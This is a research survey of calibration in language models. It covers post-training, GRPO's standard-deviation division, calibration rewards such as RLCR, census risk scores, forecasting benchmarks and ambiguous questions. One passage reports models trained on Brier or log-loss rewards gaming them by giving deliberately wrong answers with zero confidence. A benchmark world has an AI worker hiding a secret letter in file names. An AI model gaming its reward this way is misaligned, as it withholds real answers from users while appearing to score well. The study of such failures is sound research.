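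This explanation makes the testable prediction that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason step by step, because the final answer to a hard problem is difficult to predict before the work is done. Instruction tuning on example answers can preserve calibration because it also uses log loss, but reinforcement learning lacks this safeguard.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

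Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

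The base version of Mistral-7B and an instruction-tuned version were both better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The result fits the theory, but it comes from a single family of models.

Post-training did not always lead to overconfidence. When post-trained models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on a harder set of problems. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on mathematics. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up much less than 100% of the samples.

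Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training small LoRA add-ons to predict a base model's own final answers from the question alone, across five Qwen models and three styles of answer. Calibration was better where the add-on could predict the answers well, and most of the worst cases involved step-by-step reasoning.

The theory may also explain why base language models are less overconfident than the image networks of 2017. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate is falling, even if the loss is rising.

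A semantically calibrated base model may still be unable to state its confidence accurately in words. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B to write a confidence next to each of its answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The model was right 40% of the time and had an ECE of 53 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence must have averaged around 93%.

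### A reward for correct answers alone

Suppose that for one type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the question shows which applies. A calibrated base model writes A in 60% of its samples and is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always writes A is right 60% of the time. If post-training gives a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average reward is highest when the model always writes A. Its samples then all agree, so they no longer show that the answer is in doubt.

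Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The expected reward on a question is the total probability of all the correct responses, so putting 100% on a single correct response is optimal. Dividing the probability among several correct responses gives the same expected reward, although the paper claims that every optimal solution puts it all on one. Either way, the reward gives no reason to keep any probability on alternatives that are less likely to be right.

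They tested this by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. During training, the model's average confidence on the AIME 2024 competition problems, calculated from its token probabilities, rose from about 88% to more than 98%.

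Ma and colleagues conclude that the training made overconfidence worse, but their figures do not clearly support this. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the part of the ECE due to overconfidence rose from 31 to 36 points, while the full ECE fell from 31 to 25. A part can't be larger than the whole, so at least one of the final figures must be wrong. Accuracy on the AIME problems rose by 15 points, more than confidence did. The model clearly became more certain, but the average gap between its confidence and accuracy may well have shrunk.

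Damani and colleagues' results show why both can happen. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA with a reward for correctness alone, then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40% | 63% | 53 points | 37 |
| Average of six other datasets | 53% | 54% | 40 | 46 |

After training, the ECE in both rows equals the error rate, as it would for a model that always states 100% confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose more than confidence did, so overconfidence fell. On the other datasets, confidence rose but accuracy barely changed, so overconfidence grew. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a similar effect after training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. On other subjects, its accuracy fell from 51% to 47% and its ECE rose from 34 to 48 points.

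Training on correctness can also make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct response to a question gets higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question. During GRPO training, this share fell steadily while accuracy rose. They trace the problem to updates that depend only on the rewards. A correct response gets the same update whether its confidence is already far above that of the wrong responses or still below it. Training therefore keeps sharpening easy cases, and wrong responses gain confidence too. Their alternative, CAPO, shrinks the update as the confidence gap widens. It improved the ranking of correct over wrong responses by up to 15%, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's.

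Wang, Lou and colleagues had already removed the division by the standard deviation, so it can't have caused this problem. For right-or-wrong rewards, the division mainly changes how much each question counts and leaves the best answer to each question the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, a small gain on a question that the model gets right 99% of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50%. But when a model predicts the probability of a chance event, the division changes which prediction training favours.

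### How dividing by the spread creates overconfidence

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) study a model that writes the probability of an event, such as the success of an experiment. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so training on it should produce calibrated predictions.

Suppose the true chance of the event is 70% and a group contains four predictions. GRPO scores all four against the same outcome. The table shows each prediction's reward minus the group average for both outcomes, and then the average over the two outcomes (weighted 70% and 30%), first without the division and then with it:

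| Prediction | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | **+0.05** | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 | **+0.44** |

Without the division, training favours 70%, the correct prediction, and makes 90% less likely, but with the division it favours 90%. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15 when the event happens and 0.52 when it doesn't, because a prediction of 90% is penalised heavily if the event doesn't happen. Dividing by these numbers therefore increases the reward for a confident success far more than the penalty for a confident mistake.

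The problem gets worse as training continues. If all the predictions in a group lie close to some value p̂, the spread of the rewards is proportional to 1/p̂ when the event happens and to 1/(1 − p̂) when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore multiplies the weights of the two outcomes by p̂ and 1 − p̂, and training moves the predictions towards a target with

target odds = true odds × current odds

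If the true chance is 70%, a group of predictions near 70% has a target of 84%. Once the predictions reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and this continues up to the highest probability the model can state. If the true chance is below 50%, the predictions fall to the lowest probability it can state. The Brier score leads to the same formula, and Bereket and Leskovec's simulations with that score show a similar bias.

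They compared GRPO with two other algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out* (RLOO) instead subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. As used here, neither divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments |
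|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.9 points | 29.2 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| RLOO | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| PPO | 0.5 | 3.8 |

The artificial data had 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. GRPO ended up predicting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. In the gene experiments, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a cell. All four algorithms were about equally accurate within each test, at 75% on the artificial data and 67% to 68% on the gene data.

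Leaving out the division fixes this. Bereket and Leskovec prove that the average update then equals the correct one multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. This makes the steps slightly smaller but does not change their direction.

With more than two possible outcomes, the bias can also make a model underconfident. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that, in large groups, the division effectively replaces each outcome's true probability with that probability divided by the spread of rewards for the outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to one. If the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the rewards vary twice as much when the first outcome occurs as when either of the others does, training pushes the model towards 43%, 43% and 14%. In their tests on forecasting world events, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often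 the top-ranked outcome was right.

### Rewards that are highest for the true probability

Reinforcement learning can also teach calibration if the reward depends on the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), in which the model writes an answer and a confidence q. Its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A higher p gives a higher reward, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

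The training data was a version of HotpotQA with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs missing, so the text often didn't settle the answer. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, RLCR cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on this task from 37 points to 3, while accuracy fell from 63% to 62%. On the six other datasets, the ECE fell from 46 points to 21 and accuracy rose from 54% to 56%. An error of 21 points is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

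In RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 9, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get the highest possible reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error in RLCR with log loss causes a similar problem. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer gets 0. The honest answer has the higher expected reward only if it has at least a 65% chance of being right.

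Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn this trick. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score or log loss alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. Combining correctness with log loss reduced accuracy on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs from 21% to 2% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 20% on the easiest. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That might be sensible when the relevant paragraphs are missing, but the model also did not answer many questions it could have answered.

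Even among rewards that can't be exploited in this way, the choice of reward affects calibration. Tan and colleagues compared several rewards that are all highest when the model states the true probability, but that differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Models trained with a lighter penalty for overconfidence tended to be more overconfident. In theory, all these rewards lead to the same confidence, but limited models with limited training don't fully reach it.

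### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In Damani and colleagues' first experiments, RLCR cost almost no accuracy. Lee and Lee compared it with a correctness-only reward on three models trained on mathematics, and the cost varied widely:

| Model | Mathematics, correctness only | Mathematics, RLCR | Other subjects, correctness only | Other subjects, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
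| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 59.5% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

RLCR reduced the ECE in every case. Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning and penalises high confidence when the answer is wrong. It recovered some of the lost accuracy on mathematics and lowered the ECE further.

Ma and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is fundamental. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on correct responses, the update that raises accuracy also raises confidence, while the update that improves calibration lowers both. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns which answers and confidences earn the highest reward, not the direction of a single training step. A model can lose accuracy during training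 even if the reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and calibrated.

The measured loss of accuracy from a calibration reward also depends on the comparison. On AIME 2024, Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 33% for RLCR and 40% for GRPO when both models stated a confidence. Averaged over five tests, the difference was less than one point (56.5% and 57.4%). GRPO's average was 60.4% when the model didn't have to state a confidence, so part of the apparent loss may come from the change of prompt.

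The proposed solution, DCPO, rewards the part of the response containing the answer separately from the part containing the confidence. It trains the confidence to match a mixture of the share of correct responses in the group and whether this response was correct. DCPO's average accuracy was 60.8%. Its ECE was 13 points, compared with 14 for RLCR and 37 for GRPO's stated confidence.

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward, the negative absolute distance from the target, isn't always highest when the model states the true probability. Suppose that 70% of the responses to a question are correct, the model can't tell which, and the two targets have equal weight. The combined target is then 85% for a correct response and 35% for a wrong one. The average distance is smallest at 85%, so the reward favours overconfidence by 15 points. DCPO's good results suggest that this flaw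 matters less in practice than separating the rewards, but its remaining errors were mostly overconfidence.

### Models that rarely state low confidence

A calibration reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model outputs. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence. The update for each value is proportional to how often the model outputs it. If a model outputs 95% almost every time, training has few chances to reward 40%, even on questions where 40% would be right.

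In one study, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Accuracy was 39% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 10% lower. The model had moved between a few high confidence values without learning to recognise hard questions. Ma and colleagues got a more favourable result with the same model. After RLCR, it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 75% of the time, up from 61% before training. Differences in the training or the prompts may explain why the results differ.

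Wang, Luo and colleagues propose supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of correct responses and its own correctness (0 or 1). They then select equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the training data contains low confidence as often as high. On wrong responses, they train only the stated confidence, to keep the model from imitating bad reasoning. Across 16 tests, this improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

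## Can language models give sound probabilities for outcomes the evidence does not settle?

Language models can often rank people and events by risk without training examples, but the probabilities they give are frequently far from the true ones. The size of the error depends on the model, the task and the form of the answer. The best forecasting systems now score about as well as professional forecasters on real events, but that result is for overall scores, not calibration.

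Most tests of language models cannot measure whether they give sound probabilities for uncertain outcomes, because the questions have one right answer. A model that knows the capital of France, for example, should be nearly certain of it. On such a quiz, a model that is right 95% of the time and 99% confident about everything is overconfident by only 4 points. Suppose the same model then predicts whether strangers earn more than $50,000, a task on which even an excellent predictor is right only 82% of the time. If it stays 99% confident, it is overconfident by at least 17 points. The quiz only requires the model to recognise the gaps in its own knowledge, but giving sound probabilities for incomes also requires it to know how much earnings vary among people with the same job and education.

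### Predicting a stranger's income

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) builds such a test from a large US Census Bureau survey. Each case describes one working person by ten features: age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, position in the household, weekly hours, sex and race. The prompt identifies the person as a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents, lists the features, and offers two lettered answers, income below or above $50,000. The model's risk score is the probability it gives the letter for "above", divided by the total probability of the two letters. Models tend to favour answers in one position, so the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the scores.

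They tested 17 models on data about 160,000 people, without giving the models labelled examples. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on data about 1.5 million other people. ECE here measures the gap between the stated chance of a high income and the share of people who had one.

| Model | ROC-AUC, letter | ECE, letter | ROC-AUC, number | ECE, number |
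|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 24 points | 0.83 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 20 | 0.82 | 27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 27 | 0.84 | 25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 17 | 0.82 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 21 | 0.84 | 11 |
| Yi 34B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 19 | 0.80 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 3 | – | – |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0 | – | – |

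With lettered answers, most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but their ECE ranged from 14 to 63 points. The base version of Gemma 2B had the lowest ECE but could barely rank people. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000. Giving everyone a 37% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.233, and eight of the 17 models did worse.

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but the base model was underconfident by 7 points on average and the instruction-tuned model was overconfident by 22. Most base models kept their scores close to 50%, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0% or 100%, which would be expected if post-training rewards committing to an answer.

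The base Llama model's ECE of 20 points is much larger than its average underconfidence, so underconfidence can't explain all of its calibration error. It classified only 70% of people correctly, while the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x7B, with the same ROC-AUC, classified 78% correctly. Many of Llama's scores were probably on the wrong side of 50%, even though they ranked people sensibly.

### Asking for a number instead of a letter

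Cruz and colleagues also asked each model to write the probability of a high income as a number between 0 and 1. This reduced GPT-4o mini's ECE from 24 points to 5 and raised its accuracy from 74% to 78%. Most other instruction-tuned models improved too, and on average they were no longer clearly overconfident. Base models gave mixed results.

A likely explanation is that the two formats use different probabilities. With lettered answers, the score is the probability of the next token, which post-training tends to push towards 0% or 100%. With a written number, the model can assign almost all its probability to the token "40" and still express a 40% chance. Written numbers give a slightly worse ranking, perhaps because the models wrote only a few different numbers and so gave many people the same score.

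GPT-4o mini did not do as well on other questions. Cruz and colleagues also had the models predict whether people had a job, had public health insurance, had moved house in the past year, or travelled more than 20 minutes to work. Even when GPT-4o mini gave its probabilities as written numbers, its ECE on these four tasks was between 10 and 23 points. Each task had at least one well-calibrated model, but not always the same one, so a developer would need labelled cases to find out which to use.

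A model can also have a low ECE when its probabilities do little to separate the two outcomes. When the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B wrote out the probability that someone had moved house, its ECE was 5 points, but its ROC-AUC was 0.54, barely better than random guessing. XGBoost reached 0.74 on the same task, so the features contained useful information.

Errors can also differ between groups of people. In the worst case, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people income scores that were on average 17 points lower than those of Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The difference was 13 points for the instruction-tuned Yi 34B and smaller for most other models.

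### Taking evidence away

A sound predictor should give less extreme probabilities when it has less information about a person. Cruz and colleagues tested this with Mixtral 8x7B, starting with only place of birth and race and adding two features at a time. Both the base and the instruction-tuned version were less confident with fewer features. But the standard deviation of the base model's scores never exceeded 0.06, while the instruction-tuned model's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41.

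We can estimate how much the probabilities should vary with all ten features. A calibrated model's Brier score equals the score from always predicting the base rate minus the variance of the model's probabilities. Always predicting the base rate scores 0.233 and XGBoost scored 0.13, so the variance must be about 0.10 and the standard deviation about 0.32. The base model's scores therefore varied far too little, and the instruction-tuned model's spread was too large at its widest.

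Extra features improved ranking for nearly all the models tested, but not calibration. For base models, ECE tended to rise with more features. This makes sense if their scores stay near 50%, because more evidence moves the true probabilities further from 50%.

### Scores that are too high or too low for everyone

The census results come from one survey in one country. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 31 datasets on subjects including medicine, finance and transport. They also had the models predict other columns of the same tables, which brought the total to 316 tasks. They gave the tasks to four instruction-tuned models as questions with lettered answers. Across the datasets, the median expected calibration error (ECE) was 24 points for GPT-4o mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B.

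On many datasets, a model's probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low across the whole range, which differs from ordinary overconfidence. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a probability between 20% and 60%. The model may rank the patients well, but its probabilities are far too high overall. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because all the scores have to shift in the same direction.

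Ren and colleagues present this as contradicting earlier findings of overconfidence, but both can be true. If a model gives a 90% chance to people whose actual chance is 40%, its scores are too high and it is also overconfident. In an extreme case from the census study, the instruction-tuned Gemma models predicted a high income for everyone with high confidence and were right 37% of the time.

Badly scaled scores can still help identify cases where a model should abstain and leave the decision to someone else. Ren and colleagues measured how often a correct prediction had a more extreme score than a wrong one. The rate ranged from about 40% to 90% across tasks, where 50% would be chance, and it was higher on tasks where the model ranked cases well. A hospital could therefore send the cases with scores nearest 50% to a doctor, but only if it had reason to think the model was good at that task.

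Success on a similar task is weak evidence that a language model will give sound probabilities. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in ROC-AUC, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. Dividing each ROC-AUC by XGBoost's, to adjust for some columns being harder to predict, raised the share explained by datasets to 53%. The distribution of a model's predictions on unlabelled cases was a better guide to its skill at a task than the model's own rating.

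### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

Even 160,000 census records can't show the true probability of an outcome for one person. *ProbabilityBench*, published in October 2026, uses simulated cases so that the true probability can be calculated. In its three worlds, models predict whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, and whether an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name. In each world, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of factors, but the model reads a memo that leaves some of them out. The true probability is the share of possibilities consistent with the memo in which the outcome occurs, with each possibility weighted by how likely it is.

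In the file-name world, which is the easiest to work through, the worker hides the secret letter half the time, at a position that depends on the type of report, and otherwise fills the file name with random letters. The memo narrows the secret letter down to four possibilities. The letter at the relevant position is certain to be one of those four if the worker hid the secret, and has a 4 in 26 chance of being one of them otherwise. So the probability that the worker hid the secret is 1/(1 + 4/26), or 87%, if the letter is one of the four, and zero if it isn't.

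The benchmark compares eight ordinary language models and eight *decision models*, which return a probability directly. Each model sees 25 memos with their outcomes before it predicts new cases. The memos do not settle every outcome, so even the best possible predictor would have an error rate (the Bayes error) of 7% to 11%, depending on the world. The benchmark scores each model by its *KL divergence*, which is its expected log loss minus the lowest possible expected log loss.

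GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the other two worlds. Decision models were usually better value, and accounted for ten of the fourteen cases where no cheaper model did better.

More examples did not always help. On paper acceptance, the divergence of Jev, a decision model, fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50. GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model, started lower at 0.199 but rose to 0.411. Luna would have had a divergence of about 0.36 if it had ignored the memos and given every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24%, which it could have estimated from the 50 examples. The effect of adding examples varied considerably between worlds and between samples, and on company defaults both models improved.

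These figures don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. If the true chance of an outcome is 85%, stating 55% and stating 98% both produce a divergence of about 0.2. Part of the divergence is also unavoidable, because 25 examples are too few for even a perfect reasoner to learn the rules of each world.

Good decisions can come with the wrong probabilities. In a separate test, Luna wrote a program to classify the file-name cases, using 50 examples and an easier version of the memo that revealed the exact secret letter. The program found the rule and made the best possible decision on all 500 test cases. But it returned a probability of 100% for every match, when the correct figure was 26/27, or about 96%. Luna had been instructed to get the highest accuracy, so it had no reason to distinguish 96% from 100%.

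### Forecasting real events

Models can be tested on future events with real consequences, and they can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after their training data ended. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The questions all closed after October 1, 2025, and 40% resolved as "yes".

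| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 |

All five models were overconfident on average, though with 300 questions, Claude's overconfidence could be due to chance. When the models were more than 90% confident, 15% to 32% of their answers were wrong.

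Nel also reports much larger calibration errors, including an ECE of 39.5 points for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. This ECE is probably inflated. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50% only once. It evidently gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have made the same mistake less often, and Claude hardly at all. The gaps in the table avoid most of this problem, and by that measure GPT-5.2 was not the worst. The comparison also can't show how reasoning affects calibration, because the five models differ in many other ways.

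Claude's results are the most reliable, and they show overconfidence at both extremes. Events it gave a 95% chance on average happened 70% of the time, and events it gave a 5% chance on average happened 19% of the time. These groups contain only 20 and 36 questions, respectively.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on a larger set of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. The models received only the question and could not search for news. On the more recent half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes. Qwen2.5 32B did about as well as that constant forecast, and the 7B version did worse. Newer Claude models were no better than older ones, even though some of the questions had been settled before the newer models' training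 data ended.

### What an overall score hides

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split a Brier score into calibration error and two other parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how much the outcomes differ between groups of questions with different forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes are split. Li and colleagues calculated all three for Claude Opus:

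| Questions | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Settled from mid-2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The forecasts on recent questions were moderately miscalibrated, with a calibration error of 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between the forecast probability and the observed frequency. Perfect calibration would have lowered the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Low resolution was the bigger limitation, as expected for a model without access to news. Opus separated the outcomes better on the older questions, some of which may have been in its training data, but its overall score was worse because it was less well calibrated and the outcomes were more evenly split.

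Two forecasters can have the same Brier score but very different calibration. A forecaster that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident scores 0.21, and so does one that is right 79% of the time and always 100% confident. A score close to zero would rule out serious miscalibration, because the calibration error can't be larger than the whole score, but a score around 0.2 does not.

### Bots against professional forecasters

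The same caution applies to the strongest recent results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20 a year before that. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

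In Metaculus's analysis of the spring season, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. The difference was not statistically significant, but Metaculus notes that this doesn't prove the two teams are equal. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, though many of the bots' wins were larger, so similar averages can come from quite different patterns of forecasts.

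The result is also weak evidence about whether a language model is calibrated on its own. The comparison combines a whole team's forecasts for each question, usually by taking the median. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, was itself more than a single model, since it ran several kinds of news search, consulted language models and combined the results of multiple runs. Metaculus entered bots that gave each model a news summary and the same prompt, and none of them reached the top ten. Neither comparison includes a signed calibration gap, so it is unclear whether the bots were overconfident, underconfident or neither.

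ForecastBench also compares AI with human forecasters. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute warns that its method of extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, makes this its main objection in *Not So Fast*.

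ForecastBench also gives systems the current market price on some questions. The analysis *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants, human and AI, scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that only repeated the price would outscore most of the others, and its calibration would be the market's.

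## Do language models register ambiguity and human disagreement?

Language models register ambiguity and human disagreement only weakly. After post-training, they often settle on one answer even when several are right or people would disagree. When a model does vary its answers, standard uncertainty measures tend to treat that variation as a lack of knowledge.

### Questions with more than one answer

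Some questions are clear but have several valid answers, such as "Name an animal that lives in the desert". Others are underspecified. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Still others require a judgement on which people differ, such as whether a sarcastic comment expresses amusement or annoyance.

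Even a model that knew everything relevant would spread its probability over several answers to such questions. For the snake, the probabilities should reflect how likely the user is to mean each film, and for the sarcastic comment, what share of people would choose each emotion. A spread of this kind doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge or that it has captured real disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a wide spread may be unsupported, and that a narrow one is right when people agree.

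A spread of answers matters least when any valid answer will do, because a model that always gives the same valid answer, such as "camel", is never wrong. It matters more when many people rely on the same model or when its samples are supposed to show the range of possibilities. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats the collapse of many valid outputs into one stereotype as a form of miscalibration.

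### Why the usual measures need a single right answer

The usual measure of spread is *entropy*, −Σ p log p. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and log K when K answers are equally likely. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain when it reveals ignorance. If p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, then

expected log loss = entropy of p* + KL divergence of p from p*

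The entropy of p* is the aleatoric uncertainty. The KL divergence is the model's own error, which they treat as its epistemic uncertainty.

When a question has only one right answer, the entropy of p* is zero, and the model's error is −log of the probability it assigns to that answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, the right one gets at most 25%, so the error is at least log 4, or 1.39. High entropy therefore always means a large error. A low-entropy prediction can also have a large error, if the model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer. But Tomov and colleagues prove that such mistakes must be rare if the model often gives low-entropy predictions and its average log loss is small.

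This reasoning fails when a question has several right answers. If the four answers are equally likely, the even spread has no error. Tomov and colleagues prove that any prediction over K answers could have zero error or an error of at least log K. The error is zero if the true distribution matches the predicted one, and at least log K if the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely. No calculation from the model's probabilities alone can distinguish these cases.

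Disagreement between models has the same weakness. If four models each assign all their probability to a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, yet the average of their predictions is exactly right when all four answers are equally likely.

### Answer frequencies from Wikipedia

To build a set of questions with known answer distributions, Tomov and colleagues took two collections of ambiguous questions, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia mentions each valid answer together with keywords from the question. A second model checked that the passages stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives 35%, 36% and 29%. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

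They then tested three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified which of two questions had the larger model error. Guessing would score 50%. The ranges show how results varied across the models.

| Measure of uncertainty | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
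| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 69–79% | 49–56% | 56–64% |
| Small network trained on internal activations | 69–80% | 56–64% | 61–62% |
| Disagreement between three models | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |

The scores on AmbigQA\* are probably higher because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures ranked the errors in reverse order.

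The instruction-tuned models had almost zero entropy on most questions, even ambiguous ones, and their distributions were further from the references than those of the base models. Larger Gemma models matched the references better, but their entropy was a weaker indicator of their remaining errors. On MAQA\*, the score for entropy fell from 69% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 52% for the 27-billion-parameter one. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the answers and respond arbitrarily, so the spread of their responses indicates a lack of knowledge.

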